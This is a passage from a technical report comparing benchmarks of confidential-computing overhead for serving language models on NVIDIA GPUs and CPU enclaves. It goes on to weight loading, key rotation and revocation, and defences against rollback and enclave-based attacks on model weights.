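Verma and Drean served Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with unmodified vLLM and eight requests at once. With 128 input and 128 output tokens, sealing reduced throughput by 22%, from 569 to 444 tokens a second. With 8,192 input and 512 output tokens, the loss was smaller, at 11%, because the GPU did more work per exchange with the CPU.

Speculative decoding increases the overhead of sealing. The server uses little compute to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. This usually makes answers faster, but it requires extra exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the single-GPU overhead on Blackwell from 21–26% to about 70%. Yin and Wang saw a similar pattern with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran 1.3 to 2.42 times slower when sealed. The slowdown was greatest for a single request with heavy speculation.

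Speculative decoding may still be worth using with sealed weights. Suppose it halves the unsealed time per token from 20 ms to 10 ms, and sealing adds 25% to the first figure and 70% to the second. The sealed times are then 25 ms and 17 ms, so speculation makes the sealed server about 1.5 times as fast, compared with twice as fast without sealing.

### Results on the H100 and H200

The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Sealing often slows them less than it slows Blackwell GPUs, partly because it adds less delay to each kernel launch. In Verma and Drean's tests, it slowed launches by a factor of about 2 on Hopper and 3.5 on Blackwell. A faster GPU also finishes its own work sooner, so the same delay is a larger share of the step. With the same workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on a B300.

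The lowest H100 overheads reported from outside the industry come from ETH Zurich. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama2 7B on a rented H100 with vLLM 0.8.5. Sealing reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew.

Phala's earlier benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), found similar losses for small models. With vLLM 0.5.4 and one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B lost 7% on an H100 and 9% on an H200. The benchmark also found almost no loss for a 70-billion-parameter model, but this is weak evidence about a well-run server, because the model produced only 2.5 tokens a second on the H100, or one every 400 ms, and a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly register.

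In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a study for Mozilla's Anonym division, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses. They rented an H100 from Google Cloud and don't name the serving program. In one test they sent requests at a fixed rate, and sealing reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, relative to the unsealed figure. (They print 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the sealed figure.) In the other test they kept a fixed number of requests in progress, and the losses were about 10–17%, also relative to the unsealed figure.

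Sealing also made the server reach its limit at a lower load. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sealed server levelled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress, while the unsealed server kept improving until it reached 1.01 with 40. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity and then testing with real traffic.

The highest Hopper figures come from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a study by TU Dresden and two companies. It reports throughput overheads of 35–63% for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with TensorRT-LLM 0.17. Those numbers fit the study's token times better if they too are relative to the sealed throughput, which would make the actual losses about 26–39%. Verma and Drean measured a loss of only 8% with the same model on an H200, so neither the GPU nor the model's size can explain the difference. Older software may explain part of it. Schambach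 and colleagues also stored the weights in a compact format, which shortens each step and so makes a fixed delay a larger share of it.

### The first token and the later ones

Sealing slows the two parts of an answer by different amounts. The table gives the change in throughput and in both delays for tests that report all three.

| Test | Throughput lost | Added time per later token | Added time to first token |
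|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: B200, Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang, 64 requests | 39% | 51% | 58% |
| Asad and Grunseid: B200, Nemotron 120B, overlap off, 64 requests | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues: H100, Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| Wang and colleagues: H100, Mistral-7B, fixed rate | 15% | 13% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues: H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed rate | 17.5% | 14.5% | 28% |
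| Schambach and colleagues: H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 26–39% (recalculated) | 35–74% | 11–38% |

Sealing often slows the first token by a larger percentage than later tokens. This is surprising, because prefill is mostly arithmetic, which sealing hardly affects. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the percentage was larger because the baseline was small. The delay rose from 24 ms to 29 ms, a difference no user would notice.

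Wang and colleagues' increases of 22% and 28% mostly reflect queueing. They sent 10 requests a second to Mistral-7B and 5 to Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their other test shows that even the unsealed GPU could complete only about 1.5 and 1.0 a second, respectively. Requests piled up, and the average wait for a first token from Mistral-7B was 280 seconds even without sealing. Sealing lengthened the wait because the server worked through its backlog more slowly. The increases are therefore weak evidence of how much time encrypting a prompt adds.

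Queues also explain the most extreme result in their other test. With 32 requests in progress, Qwen3-30B-A3B's first token typically took 2.9 seconds unsealed and 20.8 seconds sealed, because only the sealed server had reached its limit. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were close to their limits, the difference was 9.7%. An operator who wants quick first tokens therefore has to keep a sealed server further below its maximum load.

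Sealing can also delay the first token when a user returns to an earlier conversation. Servers keep a record, called the KV cache, of the text they have already processed, and may move it to the CPU's memory to free space on the GPU. To restore it, the server has to send a large block of data over the encrypted link. In Yin and Wang's test with Qwen2.5-3B on a B300, sealing raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning overlap off cut the wait to 413 ms, because the restored data no longer competed with the scheduler's traffic.

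Attestation is normally done once, at start-up. In Schambach and colleagues' test, it took 1.16 seconds for a CPU enclave and an H200 together, with the verifier on the same machine to exclude network delays. A service could make attestation part of each request without repeating the whole check each time. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype tested with Llama-3 8B on an H100, reuses recent results, which reduces the time attestation adds to a few milliseconds per request.

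### Serving from a CPU enclave

A small model can also run entirely on CPUs, so no data has to cross a link to a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama2 7B on Intel Xeon servers, whose processors have built-in circuits for matrix multiplication. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study. On one processor, SGX reduced throughput by about 5–6% and TDX by 5.5–11%. Part of the TDX loss comes from virtualization rather than encryption, since an ordinary virtual machine ran 2–5% slower than the bare server.

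The rest of the added time comes largely from memory encryption. The processor encrypts everything it keeps in memory, so unlike a confidential GPU, it has to decrypt the weights each time it reads them. Larger batches also help with this, because the processor does more arithmetic per read.

Performance was much worse across two processors, where TDX lost 12–24% and SGX overheads reached 230%. The link between the processors is encrypted, and neither system reliably places data in the memory nearest the processor that needs it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama2 was too large for one processor's memory. On two processors under TDX, it took more than 200 ms per token, slower than the reading speed Chrapek and colleagues set as their minimum.

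CPUs can still be cheaper for small jobs. At Google Cloud's spot prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX server when handling few requests at once, and about the same at a batch size of 128. With longer prompts, the costs became about equal at much smaller batch sizes.

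## Whether the cost stays small across many GPUs

A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token. On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, sealing has reduced throughput by about 3% with adapted software and by 30–48% with unmodified vLLM.

### Ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result, and an operation called an all-reduce adds these results and gives every GPU the total. This happens twice per layer, so a 60-layer model needs 120 all-reduces for each decoding step.

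Other methods need fewer exchanges of this kind. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes one result to the next. Expert parallelism spreads the specialised sub-networks ("experts") of a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs and sends each token's data to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Data parallelism gives each GPU a copy of the model, or of just the model's attention layers, and a share of the requests.

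The amount of data in an all-reduce depends on how many tokens the model is processing. In a layer 8,192 numbers wide, at two bytes each, every token contributes 16 KB. Decoding 32 requests together involves 512 KB per exchange, so the delay in starting the exchange matters more than the speed of the link. Processing a 32,768-token prompt in one go involves 537 MB per exchange, so link speed matters most.

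### What sealing does to the links between GPUs

NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over NVLink, a fast connection that passes through switch chips. On the older Hopper servers, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which puts eight GPUs and four switches under one confidential virtual machine. This mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so the owner has to trust the switches, and attestation covers them as well as the GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so readable data no longer has to pass through the switches.

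The encryption also prevents the NVLink switch from doing the additions for an all-reduce, a feature that normally saves the GPUs work and traffic. On a sealed Blackwell server, the switch can't read the numbers, so the GPUs pass partial sums to each other and do the additions themselves. Some fast kernels that rely on the switch also stop working until someone rewrites them.

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200 GPUs.

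| Operation | Unsealed | Sealed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by the GPUs' copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reads by the GPUs' compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all (used to reach experts) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times |

The percentages here are calculated from the raw speeds. Asad and Grunseid label both the all-reduce and the all-to-all loss as 10%, which doesn't match their own figures. The speeds in the top two rows are too high for four GPUs working at once, so they are probably the summed speeds of GPU pairs tested one after another.

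Verma and Drean found a similar loss for large transfers. A sealed B300 server kept 89% of its normal bandwidth, and a sealed H200 server 94%. Every small exchange also took 10–15 microseconds longer on the B300 and 9–13 microseconds longer on the H200. Since the H200's links are unencrypted, encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware, which is closed to outsiders.

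Launching work on a GPU also becomes slower when several GPUs are sealed together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch on eight B200s, compared with 15.7 on one. Verma and Drean likewise found launch overhead doubled on Blackwell between one GPU and several but stayed about the same on Hopper, and they don't know why.

At 10–15 microseconds each, 120 all-reduces would add 1.2–1.8 ms to every decoding step, which would slow a fast model considerably. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, an eight-GPU server handling a single request took 5.8 ms per token without sealing. An extra 1.2 ms would have cut its speed by 17%, but they measured no loss of speed. Their software used a custom all-reduce and replayed recorded graphs, which may have avoided most of the delay.

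### MiniMax-M2.7 on four and eight GPUs

That test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active for each token. Asad and Grunseid served it with a patched version of SGLang and tensor parallelism. For their main comparison, they used 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time, and ran each configuration five times.

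Sealing reduced median throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs, from 2,458 to 2,420 tokens a second. On eight GPUs, the loss was 2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another. The reported explanation for the larger loss is that more GPUs take part in each encrypted all-reduce.

On eight GPUs with patched software, the loss grew with the number of simultaneous requests. It was indistinguishable from zero with one or eight requests, rose to 3.4% with 16, and levelled off at 5.4% with 64 and 128. On single GPUs with unpatched software, larger batches had the opposite effect because they spread a fixed delay over more requests. The patches had removed most of that delay, leaving the encrypted traffic between GPUs, which grows with the batch.

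Longer answers reduced the loss:

| Answer length | Unsealed | Sealed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 1,701 tokens/s | 1,456 tokens/s | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 2,301 tokens/s | 2,068 tokens/s | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,551 tokens/s | 2,371 tokens/s | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,531 tokens/s | 2,504 tokens/s | 1.1% |

Each row comes from a single run, and the overhead in the last row looks too low. With the same settings, the repeated runs in the main comparison gave about 3%, and another single run gave 4.8%. A fall from roughly 14% to 3% is a safer reading. Even so, an owner whose users want one-paragraph answers can expect noticeably more overhead than the headline figure.

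### Long prompts

Asad and Grunseid attribute the effect of answer length to traffic between GPUs during prefill. The all-reduces for a whole prompt move a lot of data, and the GPUs must wait for it. During decode, each all-reduce moves little data, and most of the time it takes overlaps with memory reads. A longer answer spreads the overhead of one prefill over more tokens.

If this is right, longer prompts should increase the loss under tensor parallelism. Without tensor parallelism, the GPUs have no attention results to add together, so the loss should shrink as longer prompts add computation to each step. Two sets of tests with 256-token answers and 32 requests at a time fit that prediction.

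| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across pairs of GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 4k tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8k tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16k tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32k tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The comparison is imperfect because the columns differ in model, number format and number of GPUs (four and eight). To isolate the effect of their patches, Asad and Grunseid also switched off overlap and some of the graphs in these tests, which raised the losses above what they would be on a production server.

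One of their results contradicts the explanation that prefill traffic is the main cause of the slowdown. With production settings and tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, they gave MiniMax-M2.7 prompts of 32,768 tokens and asked for 2,048-token answers, with 16 requests at a time. The sealed server produced 1,159 tokens a second and the unsealed one 1,155. This workload had 16 prompt tokens for each answer token, while the test that lost 14.4% had only four. If the explanation were right, the long-prompt test should have lost more.

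A fixed delay for each new request would fit both results better. Requests start more often when answers are short, and a long prompt gives the GPUs enough computation to hide the delay. Asad and Grunseid's advice to replace tensor parallelism with data and expert parallelism for long prompts may still be sound, but it is based on tests of two different models. An owner with long documents to process would do better to test both arrangements than to assume that tensor parallelism adds a large overhead.

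### NVIDIA's own results

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with patched SGLang, using 1,024-token answers and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 2.0–7.5% (4.9% on average) with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0–3.6% (2.8% on average) with 8,192-token prompts, so the loss was again smaller with longer prompts. The advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance is near the best of these results rather than typical.

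NVIDIA doesn't say how many GPUs it used or how it split the model across them. At one byte per weight, the model needs 397 GB, more than a single B300 holds, so NVIDIA must have used at least two. It also ran the unsealed baseline without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A fully tuned unsealed server might therefore have been faster, which would make the loss from sealing larger.

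### Why other tests found much larger losses

The results from Phala and Tinfoil look incompatible with those from Confidential.ai and NVIDIA.

| Test | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: MiniMax-M2.7, main comparison | 4 or 8 B200s | Patched SGLang | 1.5–3.6% |
| NVIDIA: Qwen3.5-397B | B300s, number not given | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang: four models of 26–35 billion parameters | 1 B300 | vLLM | 13–28% |
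| Verma and Drean: Kimi K2.6 | 8 B300s | Unmodified vLLM | 30–48% |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of metric. Verma and Drean's headline result for Kimi K2.6, a very large mixture-of-experts model, is that sealing lengthened the time between tokens by 49–118%. The corresponding drop in throughput was 30–48%.

The added time also depends on the workload. The 118% figure is for a single request with a short prompt, the least favourable case. With 32 requests and long prompts, it fell to 49%. This is the reverse of the MiniMax-M2.7 pattern, as expected if fixed delays dominate on vLLM and the patched server has removed them.

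Differences in metric and workload don't explain most of the gap. With 32 requests at a time, Verma and Drean still measured a 30% loss of throughput, about ten times Asad and Grunseid's figure on the same number of GPUs. Software is the most likely reason for the rest, since Verma and Drean found that overhead with adapted software was low on larger models too. Unmodified vLLM also loses a lot of throughput on a single sealed GPU, so a good part of the loss doesn't come from using several GPUs.

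The losses that Yin and Wang summarise as 13–27% all come from single-GPU tests. Two dense models lost 13.0% and 14.2%, while two mixture-of-experts models lost 24.7% and 27.6%. With overlap switched off, a mixture-of-experts model still lost about 5%, which they attribute to the small, frequent transfers that route tokens to experts. Asad and Grunseid's low figures for MiniMax-M2.7, also a mixture-of-experts model, suggest that better software can reduce this remaining loss.

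A throughput test can miss how slowly cached context is restored. In Yin and Wang's test, each returning request needed 1.1 GiB restored. Moving less context can reduce the wait. By default, vLLM moved far more context out to the CPU's memory than it brought back. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang instead had vLLM store only blocks that requests had used at least twice. The data moved out fell from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the wait fell from 1,615 to 544 ms.

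Yin and Wang tested the links between sealed B300 GPUs but did not measure how fast a model runs across them. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the speed of the sealed link between a CPU and a GPU. They had no unsealed measurement to compare this with, and a software fault prevented the eight-GPU test.

### Using fewer GPUs for each copy

A narrower split can reduce the cost of sealing. Verma and Drean compared Kimi K2.6 on four and eight B300s, again with unmodified vLLM.

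| Requests at a time | Speed kept on four GPUs | Speed kept on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 128 | 73% | 68% |

These figures are shares of each server's own unsealed speed, and eight GPUs normally answer faster than four. To stay ahead after sealing, the eight-GPU server has to be at least 28% faster before sealing with one request, and at least 49% faster with four.

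For MiniMax-M2.7 the choice is easier, because the model gains little from the extra GPUs. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, two sealed four-GPU copies handling 32 requests each would produce about 4,840 tokens a second, while one sealed eight-GPU copy handling all 64 produced 3,943. The two copies would be about 23% faster on the same hardware, a much bigger difference than the 1–2 percentage points saved on encryption. But each copy needs its own set of weights in GPU memory, which leaves less room for users' context.

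Both copies can run in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a page on its design for confidential containers, requires all the GPUs on a host to be assigned to a single virtual machine. But Yin and Wang ran two isolated virtual machines on separate pairs of GPUs in one B300 server, using their own launch software. The server's switches can group GPUs only in sets of one, two, four or eight, and setting up a group takes 10–20 seconds.

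Dividing the server this way leaves a gap in attestation. A host program called Fabric Manager decides how the switches route data. The customer can verify the CPU and the GPUs, but not this program or its routes. NVLink encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the customer still depends on the host for routing.

### Serving across several machines

A single server is enough for most models. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB of usable memory, which can hold a model of one trillion weights at one byte each and leave more than half the memory for users' context. Larger models need several machines, as do some ways of serving smaller ones efficiently.

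Large clusters normally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. Data must instead go from the GPU to its own machine's CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the other GPU, crossing a slow encrypted CPU–GPU link at each end.

This is awkward for services that split prefill from decode. The two phases strain different parts of a GPU, so a large service may run them on separate groups of machines, each tuned for its phase. The prefill machine then has to send the processed context to the decode machine before the answer can continue. At the roughly 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for bulk transfers, 1.1 GiB of context would take about 0.12 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.12 seconds to enter the other, plus network time. Spreading the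 context over several GPUs would help because each has its own encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid call the split a harder integration problem under sealing but did not measure it.

Encryption should slow pipeline parallelism less. With the 8,192-wide layers of the earlier example, a decoding step for 32 requests passes only 512 KB from one machine to the next, which takes about 50 microseconds on each encrypted link. A 32,768-token prompt would pass 537 MB and take about 54 ms on each link. These estimates are based on link speeds, not measurements from a working server, and they leave out the fixed delays.

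### TDISP

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard that could remove the need for a bounce buffer and for the CPU to encrypt data in software. It lets a confidential virtual machine bring a device, such as a GPU or a network card, inside its protected area. The device can then read and write the virtual machine's memory directly, while hardware encrypts the traffic and checks it for tampering.

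Direct transfers between the GPU and the network card become possible again if both support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang, and Verma and Drean all expect TDISP to reduce the overhead of sealing. None of them could test it, because it needs hardware, driver and operating system support, which was incomplete in mid-2026. TDISP covers connections between a CPU and its devices but not NVLink, so it wouldn't by itself let Blackwell's switches do additions again.

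### Racks of 72 GPUs

Another way to avoid the network is to connect more GPUs by NVLink. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's product page describes the whole rack as one security domain with "near-unencrypted performance", but gives no figures. VentureBeat reports that every connection inside the rack is encrypted and calls the rack the first to offer confidential computing at this scale.

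A sealed rack could in principle run prefill on some GPUs, run decode on others, and send the context between them over NVLink. It could also hold much larger models than a single server can. It is unknown whether the rack does this with little overhead, because no independent benchmark of it in confidential mode appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The overhead may be larger on Rubin than on Blackwell. According to VentureBeat's comparison, each Rubin GPU has twice the NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU, but 2.5 times the computing speed and about 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. If each exchange still carries a fixed delay of 10 microseconds or more, that delay will take up a larger share of each step because the steps will be shorter, as happened between Hopper and Blackwell. Better firmware or software could offset this.

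Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced on 1 December that Amazon's customers could rent Vera Rubin racks, though renting the hardware doesn't guarantee access to its confidential mode. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA extended confidential computing in October to the previous generation of 72-GPU racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. Google Cloud is adding support on its A4X Max machines, which use the GB300 version of the older rack.

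NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model developer run sealed workloads on a dedicated server without a virtual machine and manage the software itself. This suits developers that rent whole racks. It keeps the link encryption, so there is no reason to expect it to eliminate the overhead measured above.

### Chips from other makers

All these results are for NVIDIA GPUs and may not apply to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs, which use different links and software. Whether current versions of those chips have an equivalent confidential mode is unconfirmed. VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA's built-in encryption with AMD's emphasis on open standards in its Helios rack, but that doesn't establish that AMD's chips lack such a mode.

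A cloud company's confidential virtual machines may protect only the CPU. An owner would then have to attach an unprotected accelerator to a CPU enclave, the weaker of the two approaches that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

This matters most to developers that serve one model on several kinds of chip. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them. Sealing the copies on NVIDIA hardware gives little protection if a thief can take the same weights from another machine.

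## Loading, swapping and replacing sealed weights

Sealing can add little overhead while a model stays in GPU memory, but loading the model is slower because every weight must cross the encrypted link between CPU and GPU. This delay recurs whenever the weights move, which may be once a month or every few minutes.

### How long a load takes

If a model has 1 TB of weights spread evenly over eight GPUs, each GPU holds 125 GB. Every GPU has its own encrypted link, so in principle all eight can load at once.

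| Link speed per GPU | Who measured it | Time for 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 51.6 GB/s, unsealed | Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 2.4 seconds |
| 34.2 GB/s, sealed, many contexts | Yin and Wang, B300 | 3.7 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, sealed | Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 12.5 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s, sealed | Asad and Grunseid, B200 | 36 seconds |

Asad and Grunseid report both of the lower sealed speeds without reconciling them, but transfer size may explain the gap. In their own tests, the link reached 10 GB/s only with blocks of 16 MB or more, and fell to 4.9 GB/s with 256 KB blocks and 1.9 GB/s with 64 KB blocks. Using more CPU threads also slowed the link, to 5.4 GB/s with 16 threads. Verma and Drean found that pinned CPU memory was slower than ordinary CPU memory under sealing.

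The fastest reported speed for loading sealed weights comes from using several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions between a program and the GPU. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang raised the speed from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. Asad and Grunseid concluded that each GPU's encryption runs on about one CPU core at a time, but they tested extra threads within a single context. NVIDIA limits the number of contexts, and Yin and Wang report no test of eight GPUs loading this way at once.

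Real loads take much longer than the link speed implies. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose files total 63 GB, into one sealed B300. At the 11 GB/s they measured for a single context, the weights should have crossed in under six seconds, but vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds. It took just as long on the slower RTX Pro 6000, so most of the delay came from how the software read and prepared the files. They give no unsealed load time, so their result can't be used to calculate how much time sealing adds.

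Better software removed most of the delay:

- Reading the files with eight threads cut the load to 57 seconds.
- An existing fast loader cut it to 36 seconds.
- Keeping a pool of eight contexts open cut it to 20 seconds.
- Preparing the pool in advance, and closing it after the load, cut it to 8.4 seconds.

Opening and closing eight contexts takes about nine seconds, so a version that opened new contexts for every file still needed 254 seconds. The best result works out to 7.6 GB/s, which is less than a single context can sustain. At 7.6 GB/s, 125 GB would take 16.5 seconds.

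The server also has to read the weights from storage, and the enclave has to decrypt them before encrypting them again for the GPU. By Asad and Grunseid's figures, one CPU core can process 13.9 GB/s with AES-GCM, so 1 TB takes 72 seconds on one core or about 5 seconds spread over 16. A solid-state drive on four lanes of PCIe 5.0 delivers at most about 16 GB/s, so a server with a single drive would take over a minute to read the file. In that case, encrypting the link to the GPU would add little to the total time, provided the server loaded the weights onto the GPU while reading them from the drive.

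### Servers that swap models

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, a 2025 study by the University of Murcia and IBM Research, tested a case in which loading dominates. One virtual machine with one H100 served Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Granite-7B, but held only one in GPU memory at a time. Requests for all three arrived in irregular, bursty or gradually rising patterns during 20-minute runs. The server batched requests by model and swapped models to process them, with deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

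Throughput was 45–70% higher without sealing, so sealing cut it by about 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the sealed server answered 50% of requests in time and the unsealed one 70%. With 80 seconds, both answered more than 90%.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* found that sealed and unsealed models ran inference at the same rate once loaded, and traced the overall performance gap to the time each swap took. Even the unsealed GPU spent less than half of each run on inference and most of the rest on loading. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how sealing would affect a server that keeps one model loaded.

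It may also overstate the problem for servers with several small models. The three models total about 60 GB, so all three would have fitted in the H100's 80 GB, with some room left for users' context. An operator with spare memory should use it to avoid swaps, especially when the weights are sealed.

The share of GPU capacity lost to slower loading is roughly the extra load time divided by the time between loads. For the 1 TB model, a sealed link at 10 GB/s adds about 10 seconds. If the GPUs sit idle during that time, they lose 0.01% of their capacity with one load a day, 0.3% with one an hour and 17% with one a minute.

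An owner with dozens of fine-tuned versions can avoid most of this by keeping one base model loaded and swapping LoRA adapters. An adapter 1/256 the size of the model would take up about 0.5 GB on each GPU, which a 10 GB/s link can transfer in 0.05 seconds.

### One update, step by step

Replacing a model requires loading the new one, and the owner also has to control which version each enclave can open. A workable procedure follows from the key-release design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

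1. **Sign the new version.** The owner signs a short record containing the version number and a hash of the weights. Attestation can't replace this signature, because the loader's measurement is the same whichever model it loads.
2. **Encrypt it under a new key.** On a machine authorised to hold readable weights, the owner encrypts them with a new data key. A new key encryption key, held by the key service, then wraps the data key.
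3. **Approve the software.** If the loader has changed, the parties audit and rebuild it, and the owner adds its measurement to the key service's policy. If it hasn't, the owner only has to allow the existing measurement to use the new key.
4. **Attest and release the key.** The operator starts a new enclave, which gets the data key through the usual attestation check. It then decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the signed record and loads them.
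5. **Retire the old version.** After testing the new version, the operator moves users to it and shuts down the old enclaves. The owner withdraws their access to the keys and, once nobody needs to go back, destroys the old key encryption key.

Users notice no interruption if the new version loads on separate GPUs while the old one keeps serving requests. An operator with several servers can update them one at a time. If the operator has only one server with about 2.3 TB of GPU memory, two 1 TB versions would fit but leave little room for context, so a short outage may be the better choice.

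### Rollback to a weaker version

An attacker may prefer an old version to the current one. An older model might refuse fewer dangerous requests, and an older loader might have a known bug that leaks weights.

Encryption and attestation don't stop someone from loading an old model. The old weights still have a valid signature, and the approved loader will decrypt them if it can get their key. If an enclave has no permanent storage of its own, it starts with no record of which version ran before. Any storage the host provides could itself be an old copy.

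The key service is the natural place to enforce the minimum version, and it has to refuse to unwrap old keys rather than rely on their deletion. An attacker may have copied an old wrapped data key, and if one key encryption key protects every version, the service can still unwrap that copy years later. Using a separate key encryption key for each version solves this, because destroying an old version's key encryption key makes every copy of its wrapped data key useless. The owner can then no longer return to that version unless it keeps a protected backup.

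Old loaders also endanger new weights. In an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", someone starts a retired enclave with a known flaw, obtains the key because the enclave's measurement is still on the approved list, and uses the flaw to run their own code alongside the decrypted weights. The owner therefore has to remove a flawed loader from the policy of every key, including the keys of models that did not change.

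### Rotating keys

Replacing the key encryption key takes little computation, because the key service only unwraps each 32-byte data key and wraps it again under the new key. The encrypted weights stay as they are. Replacement limits the damage if someone later steals the old key encryption key, as long as the owner also destroys the old wrapped copies. It doesn't protect weights whose data key has already leaked.

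Replacing the data key means decrypting the entire model and encrypting it again inside protected hardware, which takes minutes at most for 1 TB. The new key protects future copies and versions, but not copies already stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and store them until they can get the key or break the cipher. A thief who has both the old file and its data key has permanent access to that version.

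With many cipher modes, re-encrypting the same weights also counts towards a key's safe usage limit, which is another reason to use a new data key for each version.

### Revocation and an offline key service

Removing an enclave from the approved list stops it from getting a key the next time it starts. An enclave that is already running can continue, because it has the decrypted weights in GPU memory and no longer needs the key service. The operator can stop it by shutting the machine down, but a hostile operator can leave it on.

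To revoke a running model against the operator's wishes, the owner would have to build an expiry into the loader. For example, the loader could request permission from the key service every hour and erase the weights if it received none. The loader would need a clock that the host can't slow down, and any key service outage longer than an hour would take the model offline.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner keep the key service disconnected by default and connect it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to request a key. Enclaves that are already running keep working, but until someone reconnects the service, a crashed server can't reload its model and a new server brought in to handle heavy traffic can't load one.

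This arrangement suits a model that rarely moves between servers. An operator that adds and removes servers all day would have to keep its key service online and rely more on logging every key release, so that someone can spot key requests that don't match a planned server start.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service, which differ mainly in who could change its policy.

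| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up; may already support attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can bypass or edit the policy |
| A machine the owner controls | Taking over the cloud account no longer gives access to the policy | The owner has to build the service securely and connect to it over an outside network |
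| Inside the enclave system | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build where enclaves lack permanent storage |

An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can exploit a weakness in the provider's service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, edits the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and then decrypts the weights. The attack doesn't involve an enclave, so better hardware wouldn't prevent it.

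Moving the service to the owner's machine blocks this attack, but the owner must then check attestation documents correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging engineering task. Each new generation of hardware may also bring a new format to check.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels effectively require the key service to run inside the enclave system. An enclave with no permanent storage can keep the key in its encrypted memory and never shut down. A power failure would then destroy the key and make every model it protects inaccessible, so the owner would need copies of the service at several sites. Updating the service is also awkward, because the old enclave has to verify its replacement and pass on the key before it stops.

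### Reinforcement learning, where the weights never stop moving

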